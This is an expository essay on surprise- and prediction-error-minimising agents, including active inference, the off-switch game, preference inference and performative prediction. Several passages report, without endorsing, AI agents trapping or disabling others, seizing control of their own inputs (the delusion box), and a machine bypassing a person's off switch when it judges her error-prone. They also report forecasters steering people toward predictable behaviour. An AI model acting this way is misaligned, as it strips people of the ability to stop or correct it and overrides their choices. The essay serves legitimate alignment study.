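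The dots, boxes and monsters are also very unlike people. The small world is a 5 × 5 grid with two dots, and the large one is 15 × 15 with five. Tagging carries no penalty and always works, whereas people can refuse, complain or leave. Rhinehart and colleagues do warn that an agent of this kind, deployed without safeguards among living things, "may learn to trap or destroy them", unless it estimated that cooperation would better avoid future uncertainty. They also expect several such robots in one place to try to disable each other, but they tested neither prediction.

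Less obviously, these rewards differ from forecasting error. A commuter who strictly alternates between bus and train is perfectly predictable, and a forecaster that remembers yesterday's trip has a log loss of zero. SMiRL's model p ignores the order of events, so its loss is 1 bit a day, and the only way to remove that loss is to stop her alternating. IC2 penalises her alternation in the same way. The certainty reward does not penalise predictable change, and agents trained on it stopped hardly any dots. These experiments are good evidence that an agent can learn to control objects when its objective penalises change, but much weaker evidence that a system scored on its forecasts would choose control over better forecasting.

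### When minimising surprise pays

Later work examined how the effects of this objective depend on the environment. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a field of randomly moving butterflies and in a maze where nothing moved except the agent. The surprise-minimising agent caught butterflies, although nobody rewarded it for doing so, because catching them left fewer ways for the field to change. In the maze it stood still. An agent rewarded for surprise found the goal of the maze and avoided the butterflies.

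Minimising surprise had a large effect on the butterflies on a 32 × 32 grid, where an agent moving at random caught few of them. The effect was small on a 10 × 10 grid because random movement was already enough to catch most of them.

Hugessen and colleagues used this contrast to build an agent that chooses its own objective. Before each episode, an algorithm chooses whether to reward or penalise surprise. Afterwards it measures the percentage difference, in either direction, between the entropy of the agent's states and that of a random agent's. If random movement gives an entropy of 100, and the agent can lower it to 60 or raise it to 110, the algorithm will learn to penalise surprise, because 40% is a larger change than 10%. On the large grid the adaptive agent settled on minimising surprise and caught more than half the butterflies. On the small grid and in the maze it settled on maximising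 surprise, and in the maze it found the goal.

The method worked less well in environments not designed around entropy. In simplified versions of Space Invaders and Seaquest, an agent trained on the game's score had about the same entropy as a random one, so neither objective led towards good play. Glen Berseth co-wrote all three of these studies of trained agents, which makes replication by an unconnected group more valuable.

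The adaptive agent gets credit for the size of its effect, which keeps it from standing still. That makes sense for a robot with no assigned task. In a system that deals with people, the same rule could favour whichever objective changed their behaviour more.

### Active inference and the dark room

The idea that minimising surprise could produce sensible behaviour comes partly from neuroscience. *Active inference*, a theory developed by Karl Friston and others, holds that organisms keep surprise low both by perceiving and by acting. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) presents this as a requirement for staying alive. An organism can't usually calculate its surprise directly, so the theory uses a quantity called variational free energy:

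F = D(q(s)‖p(s|o)) − log p(o)

Here, o is what the organism observes, s is the hidden cause, q(s) is the organism's belief about the cause, and p is its model of the world. The last term is the surprise. The divergence D is never negative, so F is never lower than the surprise. The organism can lower F through perception, which brings its belief closer to what the model implies, or through action, which changes what it observes.

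In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan interviews Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, who explains the theory using the example of a cup of tea. Someone predicts that she will soon be holding the cup, but her hand is empty. She can remove the error by giving up the prediction or by picking up the cup. Kulveit says neuroscientists now broadly accept that the brain predicts its sensory inputs, but many dispute the claim that the same mechanism drives action.

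The best-known objection is the *dark-room problem*. An organism that only wanted to avoid surprise could find an empty, unlit room and stay there, since every observation would be predictable. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes how an artificial agent could likewise stay where its model predicts the least surprise, even if other places would be better for its survival. The SMiRL agents in TwoRoom behaved similarly.

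Defenders reply that organisms have built-in expectations about their own states. A person in a dark room gets cold and hungry, and if her body expects to be warm and fed, those sensations are surprising. Kulveit describes such expectations as fixed. Experience doesn't change them, so a cold person can't remove the error by learning to expect cold. He thinks evolution fixed a few simple expectations and people learn the rest. Someone who has learned that she wears a sweater outdoors in cold weather expects to have one on, and that expectation leads her to pick it up on the way out.

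The theory also gives organisms a reason to explore. *Scaling active inference* (2019) values a plan by how well the predicted observations match the agent's built-in expectations and by how much information the agent expects to gain. An agent that already knows a room is dark gains little information by staying there. Curiosity can lead it out of the room, but doesn't determine what it should do once it has learned about its surroundings.

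The reply is that the built-in expectations now serve as goals. Proponents largely accept this. *Active inference* (2019), a comparison with reinforcement learning, says that prior beliefs about preferred outcomes replace the usual reward function and act as a target distribution. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) calls these beliefs preferences and gives the examples of seeking warmth when cold and water when thirsty.

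More generally, the equivalence between utilities and description lengths allows almost any goal to be rewritten as a set of expectations. "Minimise surprise" therefore rules out very little until someone specifies the expectations. The reply answers the dark-room objection, but it greatly weakens the theory's claim to explain what organisms want.

The worry about steering depends on where the system's expectations come from. If a designer fixes them in advance, the system is pursuing an ordinary goal, which may be good or bad. But if the system fits them to whatever it has observed, nothing in the objective favours one predictable world over another. Berseth and colleagues contrast active-inference methods, which encode the task in a fixed prior, with SMiRL, which estimates its distribution from the agent's own experience. They also tried combining the two approaches by initialising p with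 examples of a desired Tetris board, and the agent arranged its pieces to resemble a box or a checkerboard.

### Two algorithms for minimising prediction error

*Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) points out that active inference doesn't specify a particular algorithm. The phrase "minimise prediction error" can describe two quite different ones.

A *fitting* algorithm adjusts its beliefs until they match its observations. A designer can give it goals by adding optimistic beliefs, such as "I will be holding a cup", and the algorithm then finds actions that would make those beliefs true. This amounts to forming beliefs and separately choosing actions to reach a goal, without ever comparing actions by how predictable they would make the world.

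A *planning* algorithm estimates how large its future errors would be after each possible action and chooses the action that leads to the smallest errors. It might read a textbook, because knowing more would improve its predictions, or it might lock itself in a dark room. SMiRL is a planning algorithm in this sense, because its policy is trained by rewarding actions for their effect on later surprise.

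Suppose both algorithms forecast a commuter's trips and can send her reminders. The fitting algorithm updates its forecast when she changes her routine, and it sends reminders only if a separate goal calls for them. The planning algorithm sends whichever reminders will make next month's trips easiest to forecast. Only the planning algorithm selects its effects on people by how much they contribute to its score, so only it satisfies the third premise of the argument about steering. Evidence that brains constantly correct their predictions supports the view that brains fit, but does little to show that they plan for low error. A language model in its initial training, which Kulveit treats as an edge case of active inference, only fits its predictions to data.

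### An agent that can alter its own inputs

Filan raises the puzzle that someone who predicts she will see a cup of tea could fulfil the prediction by looking at a photograph of one. An agent that minimises errors in predicting its observations can likewise change what it observes without changing the world.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) analyses an extreme version of this. It describes a *delusion box*, a device between the agent and the world that can replace the agent's inputs with anything the agent chooses. The paper's prediction-seeking agent earns one point each time it correctly predicts its next input. It starts with every computer program that might be producing its inputs, gives each a prior weight and discards those its observations contradict.

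Ring and Orseau argue that this agent will use the box. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so the number of errors needed to identify an environment is roughly −log₂ of its prior weight. Suppose the true environment has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, while all the environments that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of 2⁻²⁰. The agent needs about 20 errors to conclude that it has a box, and about 100 to learn how the world behind the box works. After the first 20, it can set the box to produce a simple sequence and make no more errors, but it then receives no information from the world.

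A reward-seeking agent would also use the box, to set its reward to the maximum, but it could leave its other inputs intact. Ring and Orseau expect only a *knowledge-seeking* agent, which earns utility by ruling out possible environments, to avoid using the box constantly, because it can't learn about the outside world from inputs it has chosen. This behaviour resembles that of the Doom agents that watched monsters instead of killing them. The analysis concerns idealised agents that no computer could run, and Ring and Orseau argue for most of their claims without fully proving them.

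If the environment can also alter the agent's code, complete blindness becomes dangerous for the agent. Ring and Orseau expect the prediction-seeking agent to behave more like an agent whose only aim is to survive, although it would still give up some information to keep its inputs predictable. They list hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways a goal-seeking agent in the same position could reach safety.

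The delusion box weakens the case that a predictor will steer people, because a system that could rewrite its own records would have an easier way to get a perfect score. To prevent this, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining utility over the agent's model of the environment instead of its raw inputs, and notes that this requires an accurate model. For an agent rewarded for predictability, though, this change could bring back the incentive to control the world. In TwoRoom, for example, the agent scored on what it saw often hid in the empty room, while the agent scored on its beliefs about the hidden dots went out and stopped them.

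## Treating human choices as noise

Unlike the dots that agents stopped in TwoRoom, people usually have reasons for what they do. If a model of their behaviour leaves out those reasons, the choices based on them look random.

*Noise*, in this sense, is whatever a model leaves unexplained, so the amount of noise depends on the model as well as the person. Including the commuter's calendar in the model, for example, cut the noise in her choices from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, although her behaviour did not change.

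### What the noise can contain

Suppose she takes the train on 73 mornings out of 100 and the bus on the other 27, and the system can't predict which she'll take on a given morning. It could treat the bus trips as noise around a preference for the train. The table lists some things that might have happened on those mornings.

| Reason for the bus trip | Example | Helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | She tapped the wrong button | Offer to undo it |
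| Change of mind | She has come to prefer the bus | Update the estimate |
| Value the model lacks | The bus passes her father's house | Add it to the model |
| Experiment | She wants to find out whether she likes the bus | Wait |
| Difference between people | Her husband uses the same account | Model them separately |
| Refusal | She objects to how the rail company treats its staff | Respect it |

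Only the slip is a mistake, yet every row produces the same bus ticket. A system that sees only tickets can't tell them apart.

Better models can separate some of these cases, but common methods rule others out from the start. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out what someone wants from what she does. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several earlier attempts to allow for people's uncertainty and mistakes still assume that the way people choose doesn't change over time. That assumption excludes the commuter who is still finding out whether she likes the bus.

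The data may not include refusals at all. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, apply a lesson from survey research to AI systems that learn from observed behaviour. People who decline to take part often differ systematically from those who agree, and collecting more data from those who agree doesn't remove the resulting bias.

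### The Boltzmann model of choice

The most common model of imperfect choice in this field is *Boltzmann rationality*. It gives each option c, with value U(c), the probability

P(c) = exp(βU(c)) / Σ exp(βU(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best option. If the train is worth 1 to her, the bus is worth 0 and β is 1, she takes the train with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. The model treats the other 27% as error.

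*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives one justification for the formula. If we assume only that a person settles for an average result somewhat below the best available, the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions, meaning the one with the highest entropy, is the Boltzmann distribution. In the commuter's case, the shortfall is 0.27.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that, for choices between two options, the formula is the same as the Bradley–Terry model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, and a model of their choices supplies the reward. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods use a single fixed β for the overall noisiness of this feedback. If 73 out of 100 raters firmly prefer short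 answers and 27 firmly prefer long ones, their pooled choices look the same as those of 100 people who all prefer short answers but often choose long ones by mistake.

The formula also assumes that errors become rare when a lot is at stake. With a gap of 5 between the options instead of 1, it gives an error rate of 0.7%. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that real errors are often systematic. People respond to how a question is worded, weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge small probabilities. Under the Boltzmann model, someone who wants to quit smoking but smokes every evening would appear to strongly prefer smoking. The model can therefore treat a frequent mistake as a preference and a rare but deliberate choice as a mistake.

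*LESS is More* (2020) discusses another known weakness, the *duplicates problem*. If the commuter values the bus and the train equally, the formula gives each a probability of one half. If the app then lists red buses and blue buses as separate options, the formula gives each of the three a probability of one third. The predicted share of train trips falls from one half to one third, even though the buses differ only in colour.

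### Correcting the 27%

Suppose a system fits the Boltzmann model to the commuter's record and then books the train for her every morning. Each morning scores 1 if she gets the option that was better for her that day, and 0 otherwise.

| | She chooses | The system always books the train |
|---|---|---|
| The bus trips were slips | 73 | 100 |
| The bus trips were deliberate | 100 | 73 |

The gain in one case is exactly the loss in the other, and the original record is the same in both. The correction also removes the evidence that could show which case is true, because afterwards every ticket is a train ticket and the forecast "train" is always right.

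The same formula can even support leaving her alone. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives it from axioms about how an artificial agent should choose. The relative odds of two options depend only on the gap between their values, and better options are more likely. A further axiom, which does much of the work, ties the probability of choosing an option to the value the agent would lose if that option disappeared. Together with standard axioms for expected utility, these imply that having a choice is worth

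V = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βU(c)) = average value of the options chosen + H/β

where H is the entropy of the choice, measured with natural logarithms. Pitis interprets the last term as the value of being able to choose, compared with having the outcome imposed.

If the train is worth 1 and the bus 0, the average value is 0.73 and the extra term adds 0.58, for a total of 1.31. Imposing the train changes the commuter's value to 1, up from 0.73 if the bus trips are errors and down from 1.31 on Pitis's interpretation. Pitis offers the axioms as a design choice for artificial agents, so they don't show that real commuters value choice this much. Even so, they show that a good fit to the Boltzmann formula is no evidence that the less common choices were mistakes.

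### The off-switch game

How a system interprets errors also affects whether it lets people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine designed to benefit a person without knowing for certain what she wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she can allow the action or switch the machine off.

Suppose the action is worth +2 to her with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, and being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

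0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4

on average. If she always decides correctly, she allows the action only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The machine gains from the off switch because her decision tells it something it didn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a fully rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

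Now suppose she errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. This version with simple yes-or-no probabilities is close to the one in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025). Deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 2 − 0.4 × e × 2 = 1.2 − 2e

which falls below 0.4 once e exceeds 0.4. Beyond that point, the machine does better by its own reckoning if it acts without asking.

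In this calculation, e is the machine's estimate of her error rate. If she really errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 1.0. A machine that estimates 45% would value deferring at 0.3, so it would act at once and get 0.4. She would lose 0.6 on average each time, even though the machine reasoned correctly from its estimate.

The threshold also depends on how confident the machine is in its plan. If it thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, it defers only when the person's error rate e is below 1 − p. A machine that is 60% sure would defer to someone who errs 10% of the time, but one that is 95% sure would overrule her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in the limiting case, a machine that is certain what she wants defers only if she never errs. A system that learns about people can therefore lose its reason to defer as its uncertainty falls.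 That is harmless if its confidence is justified, but a model that treats missing information as human error could become overconfident.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a machine whose belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring, compared with the best alternative, is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is how quickly the probability that she allows the action rises with its value to her, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is larger when the machine is more uncertain and when her decisions track her interests more closely. The second term is what the machine would expect to lose if her interventions were random.

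If the machine treats her decision as pure chance, unrelated to what is good for her, the first term disappears. In the example, if she allows the action with a fixed probability q, deferring is worth 0.4q, which is never more than 0.4. The machine is then treating her choice as a disturbance in the control-theory sense. A machine that models a person this way never gains by letting her stop it, which is the most direct formal version of the worry about treating people as noise.

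Robots still have good reason to overrule some people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that infers a person's preferences from a series of her orders. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is fully rational. If she isn't, the robot can serve her better by sometimes disobeying, and the long-run benefit of disobeying increases with how often she errs.

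That result assumes that the robot has the right model. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose models lacked some of the features that the person cared about. These robots disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always followed orders. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience but still did better than one that always obeyed. To detect missing features, the researchers propose that the robot obey the first ten or so orders while recording how often, based on its model, it would have disobeyed a person's very first order. If its model is right, a robot that uses maximum likelihood, the simplest estimation method, should almost never disobey that order, so frequent disagreement suggests a fault in the model rather than a mistake by the person.

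The same estimation method, maximum likelihood, also protects the robot from assuming the wrong noise level for human choices. In the repeated game that Milli and colleagues analyse, changing the assumed noise level only rescales the estimated preferences, so the robot's actions stay the same. The theoretically optimal robot doesn't have this protection.

The off-switch game leaves out several things that matter in practice. In the game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. The game also assumes the machine is trying to benefit the person. A system scored only on forecasting error has no such goal, so the person's veto would influence it only by affecting the forecast.

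### The same behaviour with different preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle whether the commuter's bus trips were errors, however much of it we observe. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

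Take a commuter who always catches the train. At least three pairs fit her behaviour perfectly.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| The train | She picks what she wants most |
| Anything but the train | She picks what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | She takes the train whatever she wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Their observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation adds nothing. The observer can therefore predict her perfectly and still infer the opposite of her real preferences.

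When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the reversed account is about as simple as the original. Some absurd accounts are even simpler, because a short program can construct them directly from the behaviour. In one, she wants exactly whatever she does. A sensible account would need much more detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects the price she'll pay for chocolate, and why the effect differs for wine.

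The result about reversed preferences holds in any programming language that can express the reversal briefly. The claim that sensible accounts are much more complex than absurd ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples but do not prove. How much the problem matters in practice also depends on what the system is for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a system that only imitates behaviour can use inferred preferences that don't match anyone's real ones. The ambiguity becomes dangerous when a system uses its account of a person's preferences to decide which of their choices to override.

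To choose among the accounts, an observer needs assumptions about what people want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and observation can't supply them. Boltzmann rationality is one, since it rules out people who systematically choose what they want least. A weaker assumption is that people make similar mistakes in different tasks. A system could then study errors in tasks where it knows the goal and apply the results to other tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models in which people make good use of limited time and attention, which restricts the mistakes a system can attribute to them.

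Knowing how someone reached a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. She may want to win his money, or she may want him to win so that he'll like her. She wants the money if she estimates the odds from the cards and stays in when she is likely to win, but she wants to please him if she judges his confidence and stays in when she is likely to lose. To use this evidence, an observer would first have to know what each part of her reasoning represents, which is much harder for a brain than for a labelled program.

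A system can also use people's beliefs as evidence of what they value. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that took their approval at face value would learn to hold its hand there, but one that knew they believed they were seeing a grasp could correctly conclude that they wanted the ball grasped. Lang and Forré prove that a system can use such knowledge to recover what people value, provided that people's beliefs across the observations vary enough to separate the features they care about; otherwise some ambiguity remains. The basic method also requires an exact description of those features and beliefs. Lang and Forré admit that nobody has one, and propose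 using large AI models to approximate it.

Even a system that has a person's preferences right can have a reason to take control of her behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can replace a person's behaviour with behaviour that serves her preferences perfectly. If she is less than fully rational, the replacement scores higher than leaving her alone. Their formalism also has no neutral starting point, so failing to make her perfectly rational counts as overriding her preferences. They acknowledge that it doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, and without some term for these, her occasional mistakes are enough to justify controlling her.

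### Where less variation is better

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that organisations should reduce unwanted variation in professional judgments. For example, the price an insurer quotes shouldn't depend on which underwriter receives the file.

The statistical case for reducing variation between judges is strong when there is a right answer, because the variation adds to their average squared error, just as a forecasting model's variance does. Suppose the correct premium is £100 and two underwriters quote £80 and £120. Their average quote is correct, but their average squared error is 400. If both quoted the average, the error would fall to zero. If both quoted £120, the variation would disappear but the error would still be 400. So reducing variation improves accuracy as long as it doesn't make the average worse.

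This argument holds only when one answer is right for everyone making the judgment. Two radiologists who disagree about whether a scan shows a tumour can't both be right, but two commuters who disagree about whether to take the bus may both be right. Averaging the commuters' choices would not estimate a correct answer, because there is no single answer that is correct for both.

Criminal sentences fall in between, because no one can measure the correct sentence, but fairness is a reason to treat similar cases alike. People can also make plain errors in choices about their own lives, such as buying a ticket for the wrong date. The system should judge such a choice by what the person was trying to do, which it can ask her, and not by how often other people choose differently.

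Rodemann and colleagues make a related case for correcting people. They argue that people are fairly good at stating principles of rational choice but bad at following them, so designers should build AI systems on explicit principles instead of observed behaviour. This argument is persuasive where people share the principles. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people disagreed about what the rational choice was, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Principles of consistency also leave most choices open. For example, a commuter who takes the bus when she wants to see her father isn't violating any of them.

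The same distinction matters in RLHF. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes varying β between comparisons, so that feedback likely to reflect a cognitive bias counts for less. This makes sense when people are judging which answer contains fewer factual errors, but on a question of taste it could treat a minority preference as unreliable data.

### When the human standard moves

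So far, the system has compared its model with a person whose preferences stay the same. But the system could also change the behaviour it compares the model with. For example, a default ticket might turn half of the commuter's bus trips into train trips. The system could then refit the Boltzmann model and change the default again, turning half of the remaining bus trips into train trips.

| Round | Bus trips | Estimated preference for the train (β × gap in value) |
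|---|---|---|
| Start | 27% | 1.0 |
| After one change | 13.5% | 1.9 |
| After two changes | 6.75% | 2.6 |

The system's estimate of how much she prefers the train, or of how reliably she acts on that preference, has more than doubled, though she may not have changed her mind. Either increase also makes her remaining bus trips look more like errors.

Some writers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values, extend this argument to whole societies. They say that if algorithms control access to jobs, credit and services, people lose out by departing from the expected behaviour and give up some of their freedom to act differently. Hesitation, forgiveness, refusal under pressure and other unusual events that would expose a model's limits then become rarer in the data. A system could match human behaviour well because people had adapted to it. These writers also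 say that people who rate AI outputs already adjust their judgments to the model.

These writers offer arguments but no experiments. The first step is plausible, because people usually choose an option less often when it becomes harder or less pleasant. It is less clear that their values would also change, since they may comply while resenting it. Greater regularity can also be harmless, as when someone stops trying different routes because a navigation app has found a good one. People's values have always changed in response to their surroundings, so a change counts as damage only if it has some further feature, such as pressure or deception.

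The available evidence is hard to interpret. Rodemann and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that the preferences people showed in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in a survey beforehand. Drift would produce such a difference, but people often say one thing and choose another without having changed. Deliberately training people to fit a preference model would show that their feedback can change, but not that it does so in ordinary use.

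A better test would randomly assign people to use a system or do without it, then compare their choices and stated values over time. If the users' choices became more regular while their stated values stayed the same, the system would have changed their behaviour but not their values. If their stated values also moved towards the model's predictions, that would be evidence of value drift. The test gets harder as a system spreads, because people who don't use it still live among people who do and can be influenced by them.

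## Predictions that change what they predict

A default ticket changes a commuter's behaviour by making one option easier than another, but a forecast can change behaviour just by reaching the people it concerns. Drivers may avoid a road, for example, because an app predicts a jam there. "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a 2019 short story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, imagines a forecasting machine whose only purpose is accuracy and which ends up interfering with the world in ways nobody intended. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes a passage in which the main character keeps thinking of the boot stamping on a human face in George Orwell's *1984*. He decides that this future could come about without politics or spite, because it is "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

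Any predictable future minimises prediction error, even a pleasant one, so the machine would favour a miserable future only if misery were easier to make predictable than happiness. That may sometimes be true, since a prisoner's day is easier to forecast than a free person's, but it needs its own argument, which the passage omits.

The story also combines problems with different causes. A forecast that stocks will rise can make people buy, which makes stocks rise. This can happen even if nobody rewards the forecaster, as long as the forecast has an audience. The boot represents pressure towards predictability, which arises only if the forecaster gains from a more regular world.

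The story's prediction markets have the opposite problem, because they can reward people for causing surprises. Traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. If one-dollar contracts sell for two cents, implying a 2% chance, someone who can cause the event could buy 10,000 of them for $200 and make a profit of $9,800. Betting against the event and preventing it would cost $9,800 for a profit of only $200. A forecaster scored on its own error would do equally well in both cases, but a trader makes more money by causing the event the market considers unlikely.

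The same post collects real cases, though few are clear-cut. An unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 and ended the day at 70. A political scientist who looked into the poll thought the main motive was trolling, with trading profits second. One commenter suggests the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options as a self-fulfilling prophecy, and says that prices converged on the formula after it was published. Another repeats a possibly apocryphal story that prices already roughly followed the theory before then.

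### A forecast of a petrol shortage

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues set out the mathematical framework for these predictions in a 2020 paper, *Performative Prediction*. In one of their examples, a bank expects a loan applicant to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Their main tool is the *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the behaviour that would result from deploying each possible model θ. They use it to define a good model in two ways.

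A model θ is *stable* if, for every alternative θ′,

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ))

It is *optimal* if, for every alternative θ′,

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′))

The first definition tests the alternatives on the behaviour that θ has produced. The second tests each alternative on the behaviour that alternative would produce, so an alternative can score better by steering behaviour.

Suppose an agency announces every Monday the chance p that a town's petrol stations will run dry that week. Drivers who expect a shortage fill up early, so the chance of a shortage is

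q = 0.1 + 0.8p

The agency first announces 60%, and shortages occur in 58% of weeks. It refits its model and announces 58%, and the rate falls to 56.4%. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 50%, which is stable and is the only forecast that matches the resulting shortage rate.

It also has the highest error of all. The expected squared error of a forecast is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)² = 0.25 − 0.6(p − 0.5)²

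where the first term on the left is the uncertainty of the outcome and the second is the penalty for misjudging its chance.

| Forecast | Chance of a shortage | Uncertainty | Penalty for misjudging | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

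Retraining appears to reduce the error but increases it. On the data gathered under the 60% forecast, switching to 58% lowers the error from 0.2440 to 0.2436. Once the agency announces 58%, the error rises to 0.2462.

An agency that instead chose its forecast to minimise the error after publication would announce 0% or 100%. Both have a final error of 0.10, but 0% leads to about 5 weeks of shortages a year and 100% to about 47. If the town kept behaving as it does under the 50% forecast, an announcement of 100% would have an error of 0.5, so its low final error comes entirely from steering the town's behaviour. The extreme the agency reaches may depend on its starting forecast. If it begins at 60% and makes small changes that reduce its error, it moves towards 100%.

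Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that a stable model can have the highest loss of any model, by an arbitrarily large margin. They compare it to a person in an echo chamber, whose ideas seem sound because everything she hears agrees with them. Their results also show how strong a forecast's influence has to be for this to happen. Let s be the number of percentage points by which the event's chance moves when the forecast rises by one point. For the petrol forecast, s is 0.8. With this kind of response, retraining settles down if s is between 0 and 1. If s is below ½, the curve of squared error against the forecast is a bowl with a single lowest point. If s is above ½, the bowl is upside down, and the error is lowest at either the lowest or the highest possible forecast.

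When s is below ½, a forecaster that minimises its expected squared error still exaggerates. In an example from *Performative Prediction*, an event has a 60% chance when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 points (s = 0.2). A forecast of 62.5% would match the event's resulting chance, but a forecast of 66.7% has the lowest error, even though the resulting chance is 63.3%. Its error is only slightly lower than the matching forecast's, at 0.2333 compared with 0.2344.

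The worry therefore depends heavily on s. A published election forecast is unlikely to shift the result by half a point for every point in the forecast. A recommendation system might come closer, because it acts on its own predictions. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example, a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it.

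### Forecasts that come true

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows from publishing the forecast p, where both range from 0 to 1. If R is continuous (has no jumps), at least one forecast satisfies p = R(p), so it comes true when published.

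Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a drawing. They plot the outcome against the forecast in a square. The curve starts on the left side, at or above the bottom corner, and ends on the right side, at or below the top corner. Any unbroken curve between those two points must cross or touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. In the petrol example, they are equal at 50%.

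Simon, writing about election polls, noticed that several different forecasts of the same election might each come true if published. He showed that at least one of them leaves the winner unchanged. Others may defeat the candidate who would have won without a published forecast, so an accurate forecast may have decided the result.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecasters may never find the accurate forecast that the theorem proves exists, because they must know R, including how far the public will believe them. Retraining reduces this problem, since the petrol agency reached 50% without knowing the formula. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives efficient algorithms that find accurate forecasts from observed outcomes, even when R has jumps, though the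 algorithms may need to randomise.

Perdomo also shows that such accuracy can be of little use. In his example, an event's chance is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher ones. No single forecast matches the chance it produces, but a forecaster that picks at random between 50% and a slightly higher number is right on average. If the two numbers are close enough, its forecasts pass any continuous test of whether they match the outcomes. Its squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible, whereas forecasting 0% or 100% would give 0.01.

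Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer, because people usually make social predictions to improve outcomes. That is reasonable if the loss function includes the improvement. He notes that a designer can choose a loss that favours a particular outcome. Such a loss would distinguish a town with few shortages from one with many, whereas squared error scores the two equally if the predictions are equally accurate.

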